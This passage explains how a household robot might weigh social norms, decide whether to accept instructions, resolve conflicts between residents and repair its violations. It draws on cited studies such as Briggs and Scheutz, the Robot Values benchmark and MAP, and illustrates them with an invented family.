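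A household robot would have the same difficulty. If Ana interrupts Ben's phone call because the bath is overflowing, but not because she can't find the scissors, the robot learns only that not interrupting matters less than stopping the overflow and more than finding the scissors. It still can't tell whether burning toast would justify an interruption.

The method also measures a violation by how long it lasts. This suits noise better than privacy, since the robot could read a page of Cleo's diary in a second. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that duration is probably the wrong measure for real moral norms. They also call the method impractical on real systems because it has the same exponential running time as their planner.

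### Accepting or rejecting an instruction

A norm is only one of several possible reasons not to do what Ben says. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, have a robot check five conditions before it accepts a command. Applied to the hall, they might fail like this:

| Condition | What the robot checks | How it could fail | What the robot can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether it knows how | The vacuum is a new model | To learn if Ben shows it |
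| Capacity | Whether it is physically able | Its arm is broken | To tell Ben where the brush is |
| Priority and timing | Whether it can do so now | It is carrying soup to Cleo | To start in two minutes |
| Social role | Whether it has to obey this person on this matter | A guest gave the order | To check with a resident |
| Permissibility | Whether the action breaks a norm | It is after ten | To sweep |

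The robot should tell Ben which condition failed, because each one has a different remedy. In one demonstration, a small robot on a table refuses to walk over the edge but agrees once the person promises to catch it. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* notes that such a robot swaps Isaac Asimov's second and third laws of robotics, since it puts its own safety before obedience. When the reason for a refusal is private, the robot should keep its explanation general. If Ana has hidden Ben's birthday present in the vacuum cupboard, the robot can offer to sweep without mentioning the cupboard.

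These checks have yes-or-no answers, so a robot that is 40% sure an action is forbidden still needs to compare the downsides of its options, as described above. A robot that must break some norm whatever it does still needs weights to decide which one to break.

### The *Robot Values* dilemmas

A VLM used as a planner also ranks some values above others, but nobody in the house has chosen its priorities. The *Robot Values* benchmark by Han and colleagues is meant to measure these priorities. In one scene, there is water on the hall floor and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot can dry the floor before someone slips or comfort her.

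Models produced almost all of the material:

1. Five language models wrote scenarios about imaginary households, based on respondents to the World Values Survey in 64 countries.
2. For each scenario, they proposed 17 actions, each meant to favour a different value, such as honesty or efficiency.
3. They wrote how each person affected might react to every action, and used those reactions to name the value it served.
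4. An image generator drew the scene from the robot's viewpoint.
5. Another model rejected faulty items throughout, and one researcher spent about 30 hours checking the remaining images.

Filtering left 8,707 of the original 16,000 scenarios, with 59,612 actions. The filtering model mostly agreed with two of the researchers on individual criteria, but agreed less on whether a whole scenario should pass, with an F1 score of 0.68, where 1 is perfect. No real residents said what they would want, so the benchmark can show which values a model favours but not whether its choices are good.

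Each of the ten models chose an action five times per scene, with the options in a different order each time. Han and colleagues turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each value a weight w:

P(the model prefers value i to value j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If safety had a weight of 3 and privacy a weight of 1 (invented figures), the model would prefer safety three times out of four. The earlier finding that models favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy comes from such weights. Some of this preference may be sensible, since dealing with a hazard such as a wet floor is often more urgent than protecting someone's privacy.

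Han and colleagues then told the models which value to put first:

| Requested value | Models' success | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's default | 65–80% | about 35% |
| Different from the default | 13–25% | about 20% |

The models did change their choices, though seldom to the right action. Their scores in the second row look like guessing, whereas a model that always repeated its default would score 0% there and 100% in the first row. Even when the models could correctly name the value an action served, they succeeded only 16–29% of the time. More specific requests, such as protecting an item marked for someone with an allergy, raised the range only to 16–31%.

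Training helped much more. After Han and colleagues trained one small model on part of the benchmark, its success with conflicting requests rose from 18% to 78% on scenes not used in training. Its score on a separate text-only test of values rose only from 48% to 53.5%, so much of the gain may be specific to this kind of question. They did not test general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, so Ana shouldn't assume that writing "put privacy first" in her robot's prompt will work until someone has tested the robot's planner.

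### Who may decide

When residents disagree, the robot should first find out whether the matter is up to one of them. A person can have authority over one thing and none over another. In Ana's house it might work like this:

| Person | May decide | May not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, as owners | Which jobs the robot does in shared rooms | Who enters Dev's room |
| Ana and Ben, as parents | When Cleo has to be home | When Dev has to be home |
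| Cleo | Who borrows her headphones | Whether the robot vacuums at night |
| Dev | Who moves his papers | Who may use the family's frying pan |
| A guest | How close the robot comes to them | Rules that bind the residents |

Ben alone can't waive the vacuuming norm, because it protects everyone who would hear the noise. If only he and Ana are at home, he needs only her agreement.

People can also lend their authority. If Ana and Ben go away and tell the robot to do what Dev says, he can decide about supper and the heating, but he still can't have the robot give away the frying pan or search Cleo's room.

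### Residents with equal authority

Suppose Ben wants the robot to play music in the kitchen while he cooks, and Cleo, at the kitchen table, wants quiet to revise for an exam. Neither has the final say. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, would have the robot treat this as a set of arguments that support or attack each option. Each argument starts with a base score b between 0 and 1. E is the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers, and its final strength is:

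- b − b × E² / (1 + E²) if E is zero or negative
- b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive

Both options start at 0.5. In this invented example, Ben's reason has a score of 0.6 and Cleo's has 0.8, and each supports one option and attacks the other. The robot can add what it observes, such as Cleo putting on noise-cancelling headphones, which attacks her reason with a strength of 0.9:

| Situation | Cleo's reason | Play music | Keep quiet |
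|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Cleo puts on headphones | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| No headphones, but Ben adds a second reason worth 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The robot picks the stronger option, and can ask for more reasons if they tie. It can show Cleo which argument changed the result, and it needs no retraining when someone adds a new argument.

The last row shows a serious weakness: in a family, the method rewards whoever talks most. Civit and colleagues prove that a new argument for an option improves its position against the others, except in some extreme cases, and they present this as a way to adapt to new information. Limiting the total strength of each person's arguments would help. Someone also has to choose the base scores, and here a difference of 0.2 between Ben's reason and Cleo's decides the outcome. Civit and colleagues illustrate the calculation with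 a robot that assesses frail older people, whose caregivers may disagree with them about repeating a test, but the example can't show whether the losing side would accept the decision.

A robot has to detect a conflict before it can settle it. *MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025) divides this work among several language-model agents. One breaks a request into smaller questions, another looks up the relevant rules, and a third writes a plan and explains how it settled any conflicts. Users can then correct the plan. In each of three test scenarios, three imaginary people had 60 rules and preferences between them, which produced 12 conflicts. A single GPT-4 agent retrieved only about half of the rules and resolved as few as 30% of the conflicts, and MAP did clearly better in every scenario. Newer models can probably keep track of 60 rules more easily, and the best ones did well at recalling individual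 preferences in LUDIUS.

Twelve people then tried MAP, and ten thought finding and resolving conflicts was a suitable job for AI. Seven ran into missed rules, wrongly detected conflicts or inconsistent decisions. One complained that MAP sometimes favoured their preferences over a roommate's and sometimes did the reverse, though the roommates were imaginary, so nobody actually lost out.

The scenarios also specified how to settle conflicts. In the care home, MAP had to prioritize residents in alphabetical order. In Ana's house, that rule would always put Dev last. A household could take turns instead, if the robot keeps track of whose turn it is.

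### After a violation

The robot will eventually break a norm. Suppose it clears the kitchen table and moves Dev's papers without asking. It should tell Dev before anyone else, even if Ben gave the order, because Dev is the person affected. It should say what it moved and where, and apologise briefly.

A robot that has violated a norm should undo what it can, but undoing one violation can require another. If the robot has put the papers in Cleo's room and she has since shut the door, it has to knock before it fetches them. It also can't undo having read something, though it can delete the images and promise not to repeat what they showed.

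Finally, the robot should correct whatever caused the mistake. If it mistook the papers for rubbish, its perception was at fault, and a stricter norm would only make it less useful. If it didn't know the norm, it should add one about moving people's papers, but it shouldn't conclude that it may never touch the table again.

When the robot deliberately breaks a norm for a good reason, such as interrupting Ben's call because the bath is overflowing, it should explain why and leave the norm unchanged.

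### How a robot's replies affect people's norms

A robot can also weaken a norm without breaking it. Suppose Ben tells it to read him the letter on Cleo's desk, but there are two letters. If the robot asks, "The white one or the brown one?", Ben may reasonably conclude that it is willing to read him Cleo's letters. Williams (2018) reported preliminary evidence that asking for clarification can suggest that a robot is willing to act, even when its ethical programming would stop it.

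Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, trace the problem to the order in which the software runs. The robot can ask what an ambiguous word refers to before it has checked whether the action is permissible. They found that these questions can also make people apply the norm less strictly in that situation. Williams worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent replication. The effect is also on judgments in a particular context, and it may not last through months of living with a robot.

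The remedy is simple enough to adopt anyway. The robot should check whether it may read Cleo's letters before it asks which one Ben means. If it isn't sure, it should ask Cleo, "May I read your letter to your father?" This wording makes clear that the decision is hers.
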